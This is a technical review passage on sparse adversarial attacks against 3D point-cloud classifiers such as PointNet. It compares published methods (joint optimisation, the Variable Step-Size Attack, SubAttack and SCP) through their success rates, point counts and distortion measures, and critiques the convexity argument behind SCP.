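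Kim and colleagues chose near-binary starting weights so that each one could still become 0 or 1, but the weights near 0 and those near 1 do not have equal chances. Assuming the displacements start at zero, the penalty of 0.15 lowers every weight by at least 0.0015 in the first step, so a weight of 0.0001 drops to 0. The margin loss does not push a point whose weight is 0, and if that point has hardly moved, its weight has almost no way of rising again. The random draw of starting weights would then determine which half of the cloud the attack can use.

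The rounding rule can also change the result of the search. A point with a weight of 0.4 and a displacement of 0.05 sits 0.02 from its original position during the search but 0.05 away after rounding, so the final cloud may be more distorted than the one the search optimised. Even a weight of 0.01 becomes a whole moved point, although it added almost nothing to the penalty during the search. Rounding small weights down would reduce the number of moved points, but the attack could fail if it depended on one of the points dropped.

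The published settings do not fully explain why so few points end up changed. Over 250 steps, the penalty of 0.15 lowers a weight by at most 250 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.375, which is not enough to bring it from 0.9999 to 0. The Hausdorff term adds to this, but only for one point at a time. The implementation probably rescales the gradients. Kim and colleagues cite the fast gradient sign method as a source for their updates, and that method uses only the sign of each gradient. If the implementation does the same, every step would change a weight by 0.01, and the weight of a useless point would reach 0 after 100 steps.

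### Adding points by moving copies

The same optimisation can add points instead of moving existing ones. The attacker picks $K$ points of the cloud at random, places a copy on top of each, and runs the search on all $N + K$ points. The original points have a fixed weight of 0, so they never move, while the copies' weights start at 0.0001 or 0.9999 as before. The final cloud consists of the originals and the copies that the search selected. Taken literally, the paper's rule keeps only points with a weight of 1, which would delete the original object. Without the penalty on the count, the attack added 986 points on average, so $K$ must have been at least that large.

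Copies are convenient to start from because they add no distortion. Each copy coincides with an original point, so the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are both zero until a point moves. Kim and colleagues also state that the copies don't change the network's class scores.

Copying points doesn't change PointNet's output, because the network keeps only the maximum of each feature. If three points have values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 for some feature, copying the first gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, and the maximum is still 0.9. The small networks that realign the cloud also pool by taking maxima, so copies don't affect them either. The only precaution needed is to centre and rescale the cloud before copying, because centring it on the average position afterwards would shift the whole object slightly if some regions had received more copies than others.

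The claim does not hold for every network. If a network averaged its features, the values 0.9 and 0.3 would give 0.6, but adding a copy of the first point would raise the average to 0.7. Copies can also affect networks that use each point's neighbours, such as DGCNN. Suppose such a network links each point to its two nearest neighbours, and point A has B at a distance of 0.05 and C at 0.06. If the attacker copies B, the copy replaces C as one of A's two nearest neighbours, and A's features change although no point has moved. In PointNet++, a copy could similarly replace a real neighbour if the network limits the number of points in each group.

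On such a network, the copies would alter the scores before the search starts. Deleting the unused copies at the end could alter the scores again, so the network might classify the attacker's submitted cloud differently than it did during the search. The results for PointNet don't have this problem.

### Hard limits on number and distance

Kim and colleagues' penalties discourage extra points and long displacements, but they forbid neither. Arya, Naderi and Kasaei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications*, set limits that no altered cloud may exceed. Their attack adds at most $n$ points and keeps each within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original cloud. With $\delta$ for the set of added points and $L$ for the classifier's loss, the problem is

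$$\max_{\delta} \; L(P \cup \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_H(P, P \cup \delta) \le \epsilon, \quad |\delta| \le n.$$

They call their solution the Variable Step-Size Attack:

1. Copy the $n$ points whose gradients are largest.
2. Move each copy in the direction that increases the loss. If a copy has a gradient of zero, move it in a random direction.
3. If a copy is now more than $\epsilon$ from its nearest original point, pull it back towards that point until the distance is exactly $\epsilon$. With a limit of 0.1, a copy that has strayed to 0.14 moves back by 0.04.
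4. Reduce the step size and repeat, for 500 steps in all.

The steps start at a length of 0.1, about twice the average gap between neighbouring points, so a copy can move across the object's surface early in the search. The initial ranking therefore matters less than in the One Point Attack, because a copy that starts in a poor place can move to a better one. The original point stays in place, so the attacker's choice of which point to copy determines only where the copy starts.

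Large early steps also help the search escape positions where any small movement makes the attack worse. With 100 points and a limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 77.6% of ModelNet40 clouds, compared with 67.0% for a version with a constant step size. Starting with large steps mattered more than running longer. A version that began with small steps reached 70.1% in 500 steps, while the full attack reached 73.9% in 100.

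The table gives success rates against PointNet.

| Added points | Farthest allowed distance | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 | 36.5% | 59.0% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.4% |

On ModelNet40, an attack with 25 added points gained more from doubling the allowed distance than from quadrupling the number of points. Arya and colleagues also noticed that the added points tended to spread out. When two were close together, one added almost nothing to the other's effect, as one would expect if both could supply the same maxima.

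Kim and colleagues' penalties allow an attack to change ten points in an easy cloud and a hundred in a difficult one. A hard limit rules out this trade because it applies to every cloud in the test.

### Results on PointNet

On ModelNet40, Kim and colleagues' attack changed PointNet's prediction in 89.38% of cases and moved an average of 36 points, or 3.5% of the cloud. On the version of ScanObjectNN with background, it succeeded in 91.72% of cases with 34 points. Adding points worked about as well, succeeding in 89.01% of cases on ModelNet40 and 90.44% on ScanObjectNN, with an average of 38 points added on both.

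The often-quoted success rate of roughly 90% from changing about 4% of the points comes from these figures. The first version of the paper, from 2020, reported a success rate of 80% at about the same percentage of points. The higher rates appear in the abstract that Kim and colleagues published in October 2021 in the proceedings of ICCV, a computer-vision conference.

Most of the effect of moving points probably comes from the new maxima they create at their new positions. In PointNet's simple design, an added point can raise the pooled features but never lower them, because all the original points are still there. A moved point can also lower them, because it removes the maxima it supplied at its old position. If removing maxima were important, moving should need far fewer points than adding, but it needed 36 instead of 38.

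The attack was no harder on messier scans. Across the five versions of ScanObjectNN, moving points succeeded in 90.6% to 94.0% of cases. The average number of points moved fell from 34 on the version with background to 27 on the hardest version, where the boxes that cut out the objects are shifted, rotated and rescaled. PointNet is less accurate on that version, so it may well already classify many of the objects by only a small margin.

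### Comparison with other attacks

Kim and colleagues compared their attack with eight others. One was the dense attack of Xiang and colleagues, altered to aim at any wrong class. Two came from later work by Liu, Yu and Su. The sink attack pulls the whole cloud towards a few positions, and the stick attack gathers points along thin rods attached to the object. The other five chose points using the methods of Wicker and Kwiatkowska or of Zheng and colleagues (see the previous section), but moved them instead of removing them.

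| Attack | ModelNet40: success | ModelNet40: points moved | ScanObjectNN: success | ScanObjectNN: points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attack, untargeted version | 85.9% | 967 | 81.3% | 959 |
| Sink | 88.3% | 1,024 | 78.7% | 1,023 |
| Stick | 83.7% | 210 | 87.5% | 210 |
| Random points | 55.6% | 413 | 63.7% | 340 |
| Critical points | 19.0% | 50 | 48.0% | 70 |
| Points that supply the most maxima | 63.2% | 303 | 66.9% | 265 |
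| Points with low saliency | 56.0% | 358 | 63.8% | 306 |
| Points with high saliency | 58.4% | 424 | 66.8% | 350 |
| Joint optimisation | 89.4% | 36 | 91.7% | 34 |

On ModelNet40, the sink attack succeeded almost as often as the joint optimisation, but it moved every point of the cloud. Attacks that chose points by saliency moved 303 to 424 of them and succeeded in only 56% to 63% of cases. The results for added points were similar. The best older attack on ModelNet40 was the altered attack from Xiang and colleagues, which added 200 points and succeeded 73.6% of the time.

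Some of these baselines are weaker than the attacks they come from. Xiang and colleagues' original targeted attacks succeeded every time, both when moving points and when adding scattered ones. The re-run attacks succeeded only 85.9% and 73.6% of the time, even though their untargeted goal was easier. Something about the re-run must have weakened them, perhaps its settings or the length of its search. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the joint optimisation succeeds more often, though it is still good evidence that a dense attack moves nearly all the points.

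The attacks based on rankings have a similar disadvantage, because their designers meant them to remove points. Kim and colleagues also ran them in that form. Removing critical points succeeded on 95.1% of ModelNet40 clouds, a higher rate than the joint optimisation achieved, but it required 107 points, three times as many. On ScanObjectNN, it removed 320 points and succeeded in only 71.9% of cases.

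The choice of ranking mattered much more when the attack removed points than when it moved them. On ModelNet40, removing points with high saliency succeeded in 82.1% of cases, and removing points with low saliency succeeded in 4.2%. When the attack moved the points instead, the success rates were 58.4% for high saliency, 56.0% for low saliency and 55.6% for a random choice. A ranking designed to find points worth deleting seems to help little in finding points worth moving. The versions that moved hundreds of points also moved them much less far than the joint optimisation did, so the choice of points is not the only difference between the methods.

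In the comparison for added points, the row for adding points with low saliency appears to contain a copying error. It has the same success rate (60.96%) and the same two distances for both test sets, with 89 and 90 points respectively. Neither result comes close to that of the joint optimisation, so the ranking of the attacks doesn't depend on this row.

### How the starting choice affects the result

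If the random start determines which points the attack can change, a different start should lead to a different number of changed points. Kim and colleagues tested this on ScanObjectNN by starting from only the critical points, from all the points, or from a random selection.

| Starting points | Moving: success | Moving: points | Adding: success | Adding: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 88.0% | 29 | 90.1% | 30 |
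| Random | 90.2% | 37 | 90.4% | 38 |
| All | 91.1% | 60 | 92.7% | 65 |

The count roughly doubles between the smallest and the largest starting set, while the success rate rises by about three percentage points. Starting from all the points leaves every selection available, including those found from the other two starts, so a perfect optimiser would never need more points than it does from a restricted start. The search evidently keeps many points it doesn't need.

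The differences in success rate are less certain. The main experiment used the same random start on the same test set, but its success rate was 91.7% with 34 points instead of 90.2% with 37. That difference is fewer than ten of the 581 test objects, but it is larger than the difference between the random start and starting from all the points.

Kim and colleagues prefer the random start, partly because it also works on networks without critical points. They also say that starting from the critical points distorts the cloud more, citing a Chamfer distance of 0.00095, compared with 0.00011 for the random start. The 0.00095 is probably a misprint. If 29 of 1,024 points move by at most 0.0083, the published Hausdorff distance, the average over the cloud can't exceed about 0.00023. The published distances are averages over many objects, so this bound is not strict, but a tenth of the published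 value (0.000095) would fit the other rows. If that is the correct value, the critical start produces the least distortion of the three and uses the fewest points, but has a slightly lower success rate.

### Why the selected points are often critical

About half the points that the attack selects from a random start are critical, and about 80% are critical or close to a critical point. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds vulnerable points by itself. But much of this overlap is unavoidable, because in PointNet's simple design only critical points have a gradient and can begin to move. It is more surprising that so many selected points are not critical. Some of them may have received a gradient through the realignment networks, and others may have become critical only after their neighbours moved away.

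The figure of 80% is weaker evidence than it looks. "Close" means among the five nearest points of some critical point, and a critical point has five such neighbours wherever it lies. If a quarter of the cloud is critical, as Wicker and Kwiatkowska found for larger clouds, and the critical points are scattered evenly, a point chosen at random is critical or close to a critical point with a probability of

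$$1 - 0.75^6 \approx 0.82.$$

Critical points tend to trace the object's skeleton and so lie near one another, which would make the true probability that a random point is close to one somewhat lower. Most of the cloud probably still counts as close, so the 50% of points that coincide exactly are more informative.

### Whether 36 is the minimum

Kim and colleagues call their adversarial examples minimal, but their counts, like those of the other practical attacks, are only upper bounds on the number of points needed. The starting-point test shows that the search can end with more points than necessary. One could remove the selected points one at a time and keep each removal that leaves the answer wrong, as Wicker and Kwiatkowska do in reverse with their deleted points. This would take little computation for 36 points and would at least show whether each point is needed given the others.

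The minimum also depends on how far the points may move. The One Point Attack succeeded on 98.7% of objects by moving a single point a long way, so 36 points can be close to the minimum only for displacements of roughly the size that Kim and colleagues' distance penalty allows. Even for displacements of that size, 36 is hard to reconcile with the results under hard limits. Arya and colleagues' attack succeeded on 59.5% of ModelNet40 clouds with 50 added points within 0.05 of the surface. Kim and colleagues report 89.0% with an average of 38 added points and an average Hausdorff distance of 0.02. Even if their scale makes objects half as large, that distance is equivalent to only 0.04 on Arya and colleagues' scale.

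Part of the gap probably comes from comparing averages with limits. If half the clouds needed 10 added points and half needed 66, the average would be 38, but a limit of 38 would make the attack fail on half of them. The same applies to distance. Differences between the trained networks, or in how the two papers count successes, could account for the rest. Plotting both attacks' success rates on the same PointNet, under the same fixed limits on points and distance, would settle the question.

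The results also give little evidence about an attacker who can't see inside the model, because each of the 250 steps uses the gradient of PointNet's margin. An attacker with access only to the scores could estimate the gradient by nudging each coordinate in turn, but a cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so a full run would take about 770,000 queries. Building the altered clouds on another network takes fewer queries but is less reliable. When Kim and colleagues moved points in ModelNet40 clouds to fool PointNet and then gave those clouds to PointNet++, only 7.7% of the attacks succeeded.

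The success rate has since risen further for attackers who have gradients. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025) report in *Less Is More* that a sparse attack succeeded in 100% of cases by selecting points whose displacements strengthen one another. Kim and colleagues' objective can exploit this effect but is not designed to find it.

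## Choosing points that reinforce one another

The best set of points for an attack may not include the points that have the largest effect individually. In the earlier max-pooling example, moving either of two points alone had no effect, but moving both changed the answer, so an attacker has reason to choose points together rather than one by one.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, give a way to measure how much two changes help each other. Let $v(S)$ be the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score when the attacker makes only the changes in the set $S$. If nothing else in the input changes, the interaction between changes $i$ and $j$ is

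$$I_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

If one change lowers the margin by 0.1 on its own, another lowers it by 0.2, and the two together lower it by 0.5, their interaction is the extra 0.2. A positive interaction means the changes reinforce each other, and a negative one means they interfere. The full definition averages this quantity over all sets of other changes the attacker might make. Computing that average for every pair is far too slow, so attacks on point clouds use faster methods to find a good set of changes.

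### Grouping points by position

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shape Prior Guided Attack*, group points by where they lie. Their attack may change at most 5% of the points, or 102 of the 2,048 in each of their ModelNet40 clouds. It draws a box around the object and slides a smaller block through the box in fixed steps. The changes that fall inside the block at one position form a group. Besides a margin loss and a distortion term, the attack minimises the penalty

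$$\Phi(\delta) = \sum_g \|\delta_g\|_2,$$

where $\delta_g$ lists all the changes in group $g$. Like the ℓ1 norm, this penalty can push values to exactly zero, but it does so for a whole group at once. It also makes changes cheaper when they share a block. Two changes of length 0.3 add $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.42$ to the penalty if they are in the same block and 0.6 if they are in separate ones.

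The penalty favours sets of neighbouring points, whether or not they work well together. On PointNet, neighbours may not work well together, because Arya and colleagues found that an added point contributed almost nothing when it was close to another. Shi and colleagues describe their altered points as less clustered than those of earlier attacks, a result that the group penalty alone would not produce.

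Their solver, FOFA, keeps separate copies of the changes for the group penalty, the distortion term and the cap on the size of each change. It improves each copy on its own and pulls the copies towards agreement. If the groups do not overlap, the step for the group penalty shortens every group by a fixed amount and removes groups shorter than that. If that amount is 0.1, a group of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.4 and a group of length 0.08 disappears. Using FOFA instead of another solver reduced the attack's running time from 23.9 to 18.1 seconds.

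On PointNet, the attack changed 4.36% of the points on average, or about 89. The average was between 3.67% and 4.73% on all eight networks tested, and accuracy on ModelNet40 fell to almost zero once the attack could change about 90 points. Kim and colleagues' attack changed a similar share, 3.5%, but this was only 36 points because their clouds are half the size. Shi and colleagues did not test Kim and colleagues' attack because its code was not public. Shi and colleagues also report that the attack of Xiang and colleagues changed 7.64% of the points on average, whereas in Kim and colleagues' test it moved nearly every point. Shi and colleagues must have used a different version of the attack or counted differently.

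### Trying random subsets

SubAttack, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, measures the joint effect of many points directly. It splits a cloud of 1,024 points at random into four subsets of 256. Four subsets can form 15 combinations, from a single subset to the whole cloud. At each step, the attack tries a small gradient step on every combination and computes the score

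$$S = \Delta L - \lambda D.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the fall in the margin loss, $D$ is a weighted sum of the Chamfer distance, the Hausdorff distance and the overall displacement, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The attack moves the points in the highest-scoring combination and repeats this for up to 50 steps. Points with larger gradients move farther at each step.

Because SubAttack runs the classifier on each trial cloud, it detects joint effects that the gradient misses. In the main test, it succeeded on 99.8% to 100% of ModelNet40 clouds for all four networks. In a separate test on DGCNN, going from one subset to eight reduced the Chamfer distance from 0.00032 to 0.00017, so choosing even among random groups reduces distortion. The time per attack rose from 0.24 to 13.8 seconds because eight subsets can be combined in 255 ways.

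However, SubAttack is only loosely sparse. Even the smallest combination contains a quarter of the cloud, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many points end up changed. Using subsets of about 34 points would bring it closer to the sparse attacks of the previous section, but would require 30 subsets and more than a billion trial combinations per step.

### How SCP builds its set

SCP, short for sparse and cooperative perturbation, is the attack by Tang and colleagues that succeeded in 100% of cases. It avoids trying combinations by using second derivatives, which describe how the effect of moving one point changes as another point moves. For a cloud of 1,024 points, it works as follows:

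1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every point and keep the 256 points with the largest gradients as candidates.
2. Start a set from these candidates and compute its Hessian block, the matrix of second derivatives for the coordinates of the points in the set. Each point adds three rows and three columns.
3. Test the remaining candidates one at a time, and add each one that keeps the block positive definite, or very nearly so.
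4. Move only the points in the final set. The attack uses the optimisation of Xiang and colleagues, with ten rounds of 500 steps, to look for the smallest displacements that change the answer.

A matrix $H$ is positive definite if $v^\top H v > 0$ for every nonzero vector $v$. For a Hessian block, this means the loss curves upwards in every direction in which the attack could move the chosen points. Tang and colleagues argue that the loss is then strictly convex near the original cloud, and that displacements reinforce one another where the loss is strictly convex.

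Each test adds one candidate to a block that has already passed. The enlarged block is

$$H' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ B^\top & C \end{bmatrix},$$

where $A$ belongs to the current set, $C$ contains the candidate's own second derivatives, and $B$ contains those that link the candidate to the set. If $A$ is positive definite, $H'$ is positive definite exactly when the Schur complement $C - B^\top A^{-1} B$ is. For a single candidate this is only a 3 by 3 matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue, which Tang and colleagues call the Schur surplus, is the lowest curvature in any direction:

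$$S_s = \lambda_{\min}\left(C - B^\top A^{-1} B\right).$$

SCP accepts the candidate if $S_s > -10^{-6}$. The small tolerance allows for rounding errors and lets in borderline points.

### The test on three points

Suppose that three points X, Y and Z can each move along only one axis, so that every point has a single row and column. Their second derivatives are

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

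The set starts with X, so $A = 2$. For Y, $B = 1$ and $C = 2$, and the surplus is

$$2 - 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 = 1.5.$$

SCP adds Y. For Z, the links to X and Y are 1 and −1, and the calculation becomes

$$1 - \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} = 1 - 2 = -1.$$

SCP rejects Z because the loss curves downwards when X moves by 1 and Y and Z each move by −1, since $v^\top H v = -1$ for $v = (1, -1, -1)$. Z would have passed with a surplus of 0.5 if either X or Y had been the only other point in the set, so checking pairs cannot replace testing the whole set.

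The result also depends on the order in which SCP tests the candidates. If it tested Z before Y, it would accept Z, and Y would then have a surplus of −3. The final set would be X and Z instead of X and Y. A different order might also produce a larger or smaller set, so the greedy procedure does not guarantee the best set, even by its own criterion.

### Convexity and reinforcement

The argument linking this test to reinforcement has two problems. Write $L(\delta)$ for the loss after a displacement $\delta$. Tang and colleagues call the displacements $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_t$ of the chosen points cooperative if

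$$L\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \delta_i\right) > \sum_i \alpha_i L(\delta_i),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1. They then state that strict convexity is enough to guarantee this. But strict convexity guarantees the reverse. As Boyd and Vandenberghe define it in *Convex functions*, the value of a strictly convex function at an average of different inputs is below the average of its values. For example, the function $x^2$ is 1 at $x = 1$, halfway between 0 and 2, but the average of its values at 0 and 2 is 2.

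The reversed inequality could still favour the attacker, depending on whether the attack lowers or raises the loss. SCP minimises the loss, so a joint loss below the average helps the attack, and one could read the printed sign as a mistake. If the attack instead tried to raise the loss, strict convexity would put the combined displacement at a disadvantage.

The second problem remains even with the sign corrected, because the inequality concerns scaled-down displacements. With two points and equal weights, the left side describes a cloud in which both points have moved halfway. The right side averages over two clouds, in each of which one point has moved all the way and the other has stayed put. An attacker wants to know what happens when both points move all the way.

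The difference matters even in a simple case. Suppose X and Y move by $x$ and $y$, and the attack minimises

$$L(x, y) = 6 - 3x - 3y + x^2 + xy + y^2.$$

This function has the same second derivatives for X and Y as the matrix above, so the pair passes SCP's test.

| Movement | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – |
| X by 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Y by 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Both by 0.5 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Both by 1 | 3 | 3 |

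Moving both points halfway gives a loss of 3.75, which is below the average of 4, as convexity requires. But moving both all the way lowers the loss by only 3, while the reductions from moving each point alone add up to 4. The points therefore interfere with each other even though they pass the test.

A result from Wang and colleagues identifies what the test overlooks. For small changes $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ to two input values, they prove that the interaction is approximately

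$$\delta_i H_{ij} \delta_j,$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the entry of the Hessian that links the two values. If the attack minimises the loss, this product has to be negative for the changes to reinforce each other. In the example it is +1. Changing the link between X and Y from 1 to −1 would make the joint fall 5 instead of 3, but the Schur surplus would still be 1.5, because the sign cancels out in $B^\top A^{-1} B$. With no link at all, the surplus would rise to 2. The test therefore gives its highest marks to points that do not interact.

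The test may still be useful because a strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, so an optimiser that follows the gradient is less likely to get stuck. This would make the chosen points easier to optimise together, but it would not make them reinforce one another.

Tang and colleagues also counted, for each point that SCP moved on PointNet, how many other points satisfied the printed inequality with it and how many satisfied the reverse. Some points satisfied the printed inequality with dozens of others, and a few with more than a hundred, while counts for the reverse were very low. Under strict convexity, every pair in the chosen set would satisfy the reverse. That set contains only about 34 points, so the counts must include points outside it. They therefore do not rule out convexity within the set, but they do not support the claim that convexity is the source of the cooperation either.

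### Where the curvature comes from

The test also depends on which loss SCP uses. In a piecewise linear network, such as the simple design of PointNet, the class scores are linear near almost any given input, so all the curvature comes from the loss. For the cross-entropy, the standard training loss, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive the Hessian exactly:

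$$H = W\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\right) W^\top.$$

The columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores, and $p$ lists the class probabilities. The Hessian has no direction of downward curvature, which *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) also proves for both two-class and multi-class classifiers.

Tang and colleagues give the negative cross-entropy as an example of a loss for SCP to minimise. Negating the cross-entropy reverses its curvature, so this loss never curves upwards in such a network. No point could pass the strict test, and only points with almost no curvature would pass with the tolerance.

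The curvature of the ordinary cross-entropy has the right sign, but the loss curves in too few directions. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) shows that the rank of the loss's Hessian, the number of independent directions in which the loss curves, is at most the number of classes. ModelNet40 has 40 classes and each point needs three directions, so a positive definite block could contain at most 13 points, while SCP's sets for PointNet contain 34.

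The full PointNet, however, is not piecewise linear, because it multiplies the coordinates by a realignment matrix that it computes from the same cloud. This adds curvature, which can be positive or negative. SCP may therefore select points partly by their effect on the realignment, though nobody has tested this.

Another limitation is that a Hessian describes the loss only very close to the original cloud. Reinforcement under max-pooling often happens further away, when one point replaces another as the source of a maximum. Until then, the replacement point may have a gradient of zero, which would put it at the bottom of SCP's list of candidates.

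Second derivatives may add little to the gradient when the network is confident in its classification. Singla and colleagues prove that, with many classes and a probability close to 1 for the predicted class, the loss curves almost entirely along one direction, which is nearly parallel to the gradient. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, including second derivatives barely changed which pixels appeared important when the network was confident, but made more difference when it was unsure.

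### Results on four networks

SCP performed very well despite these gaps in the theory. The table compares its results on ModelNet40 with those of Kim and colleagues' attack, using figures Tang and colleagues report for both. Point Transformer and Mamba3D are newer networks that combine information from many points before classifying the cloud.

| Network | SCP: success | SCP: points moved | Kim and colleagues: success | Kim and colleagues: points moved |
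|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 100% | 34 | 89.4% | 36 |
| DGCNN | 100% | 62 | 73.6% | 138 |
| Point Transformer | 100% | 52 | 54.7% | 207 |
| Mamba3D | 100% | 49 | 73.3% | 74 |

SCP also succeeded every time on ScanObjectNN, where it moved between 32 and 60 points. Its advantage in the number of points moved is tiny on PointNet and much larger on the other networks. On Point Transformer, it moved a quarter as many points as Kim and colleagues' attack and succeeded almost twice as often. Moving 49 of 1,024 points means moving about one twentieth of them, so the reduction from dense attacks is smaller than the two orders of magnitude that Tang and colleagues claim.

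These results do not show that the Schur test is responsible, because SCP differs from the older attack both in how it chooses points and in how it optimises them, using many more steps. One could separate the two effects by running the same optimisation on the 34 points with the largest gradients, or on 34 random points from the 256 candidates, but Tang and colleagues report neither comparison. The One Point Attack's results on PointNet show that a high success rate is possible without points reinforcing one another.

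Tang and colleagues compared their greedy selection with a version that computes the full Hessian and searches it for cooperative points. For a cloud of 1,024 points, the full matrix has 3,072 rows, while a matrix for 256 candidates has only 768. On PointNet, the greedy version took 11.7 seconds and the full version 87.9 seconds. Both succeeded on every object and moved 34 points, with Chamfer distances of 0.0000741 and 0.0000746. The greedy version's Hausdorff distance was slightly larger, at 0.00315 compared with 0.00297. On the other three networks, the greedy version was also about eight times as fast and gave nearly the same results. The shortcut therefore makes the attack almost no worse, but since both versions look for positive curvature, their similar results are little evidence of whether positive curvature is worth looking for.

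If SCP does find points that interact strongly, its altered clouds may work poorly on other networks. Wang and colleagues built adversarial images on four ImageNet networks and found that those with stronger interactions did less damage against a different type of network. Penalising interactions during the attack made the images transfer better. Tang and colleagues leave transfer to future work. Shi and colleagues, who do not select for interaction, report transfer rates above 50% for 25 of the 56 ordered pairs of different networks they tested.

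### A printed patch

Tang and colleagues also tried SCP on physical objects. They required the chosen points to lie close together, so the altered region formed a single patch of surface. They then 3D-printed the original object and the patch, attached the patch, scanned the result and gave PointNet a new sample of points from the scan. PointNet classified the printed objects correctly without their patches and incorrectly with them.

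This makes the attack more practical than one that needs scattered points to float at exact positions in space. But Tang and colleagues show only a few pictured examples and give no success rate. They also don't test arbitrarily shaped patches of the same size, which might fool PointNet too. The 34 points from the main experiment don't apply to this trial, because the attack had to choose from a smaller region and the scanner recorded a new set of points across the whole object.

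## The trade-off between few changes and small changes

An attacker who moves fewer points usually has to move them further. The number of moved points does not show how far they moved, and the usual distances measure this incompletely.

### The same total movement, spread three ways

Suppose three attacks fool a classifier on a cloud of 1,024 points. One moves a single point by 0.72, another moves 36 points by 0.02 each, and the third moves every point by about 0.0007. The total movement is 0.72 in each case, so the mean displacement over the whole cloud is also the same.

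| Points moved | Mean displacement | Largest displacement | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 36 | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.022 |

The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared displacements, so one long move adds more to it than many short moves with the same total. The first attack changes the fewest points, while the last has the lowest maximum displacement and the lowest ℓ2 size. Their mean displacements are the same, although their maximum displacements differ by a factor of a thousand.

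### What Chamfer and Hausdorff distance miss

If every moved point is still closest to its own original position, the Chamfer distance in Kim and colleagues' version is 0.0007 for all three attacks. The Hausdorff distance equals the largest displacement, so it differs between the attacks, but it does not depend on how many points move. It is 0.02 whether an attack moves one point or all 1,024 by 0.02.

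The choice between the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances matters when an attack uses one of them as a penalty. Kim and colleagues use weights of 0.15 per selected point and 50 for the distance. With these weights and the Chamfer distance, the total penalty would be 0.15 + 0.035 = 0.185 for moving one point by 0.72, and 5.4 + 0.035 = 5.435 for moving 36 points by 0.02 each. With the Hausdorff distance, the totals would be 36.15 and 6.4. The single distant point therefore has the lower penalty under Chamfer but the higher one under Hausdorff, which fits Kim and colleagues' observation that the Hausdorff distance produced fewer outlying points.

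Both distances can also be small when a point moves far, because they depend only on the nearest point of the other cloud. Suppose a point on the headboard of a bed moves by 0.72 and lands 0.01 from a point on the footboard, in a cloud where neighbouring points are 0.04 apart. The moved point is now 0.01 from the original cloud, and the place it left is 0.04 from the nearest remaining point. The Hausdorff distance is only 0.04 and the Chamfer distance about 0.00004. These values are reasonable for comparing shapes, because the bed's surface has hardly changed, but they are a poor measure of how far the point moved.

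The earth mover's distance avoids this problem. It pairs each point of one cloud with exactly one point of the other, chooses the pairing with the smallest total length, and (in the version used here) divides that total by the number of points. Pairing the moved point with its new neighbour on the footboard would leave that neighbour's copy in the other cloud without a partner. Re-pairing could at best replace the long move with a chain of shorter ones from headboard to footboard, which would still add up to at least 0.72.

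### Published attacks on PointNet

The table shows results on ModelNet40 from Tan and Kotthaus for the One Point Attack and from Kim and colleagues for the rest.

| Attack | Success | Points moved | Hausdorff distance | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Point Attack | 98.7% | 1 | 0.845 | 0.00086 |
| Joint optimisation | 89.4% | 36 | 0.0188 | 0.00016 |
| Stick | 83.7% | 210 | 0.149 | 0.0049 |
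| Points that supply the most maxima | 63.2% | 303 | 0.0025 | 0.00057 |
| Points with low saliency | 56.0% | 358 | 0.0025 | 0.00065 |
| Points with high saliency | 58.4% | 424 | 0.0025 | 0.00075 |
| Dense attack, untargeted version | 85.9% | 967 | 0.0238 | 0.00018 |
| Sink | 88.3% | 1,024 | 0.192 | 0.0077 |

Kim and colleagues' joint optimisation beats the dense, stick and sink attacks on every measure. It also changes fewer points and succeeds more often than the three saliency-based attacks, but its largest displacement, measured by Hausdorff distance, is 7.5 times theirs. Five of the eight attacks that Kim and colleagues compare with their own have a smaller Hausdorff distance.

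The Chamfer distance reverses the comparison with the saliency-based attacks. It is around four to five times as large for them as for the joint optimisation, because they move many more points. Multiplying the Chamfer distance by 1,024 and dividing by the number of moved points gives a rough average distance per moved point. This average is about 0.0019 for the saliency-based attacks and 0.0044 for the joint optimisation, much less than the 0.0188 for the joint optimisation's farthest point.

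The saliency-based attacks probably had a preset limit on how far points could move, because their Hausdorff distances, and that of an attack on random points, are all within about 1% of 0.0025 on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. The low success rates of the saliency-based attacks may reflect this limit as much as a poor choice of points. Kim and colleagues do not report how often their own attack succeeds under the same limit.

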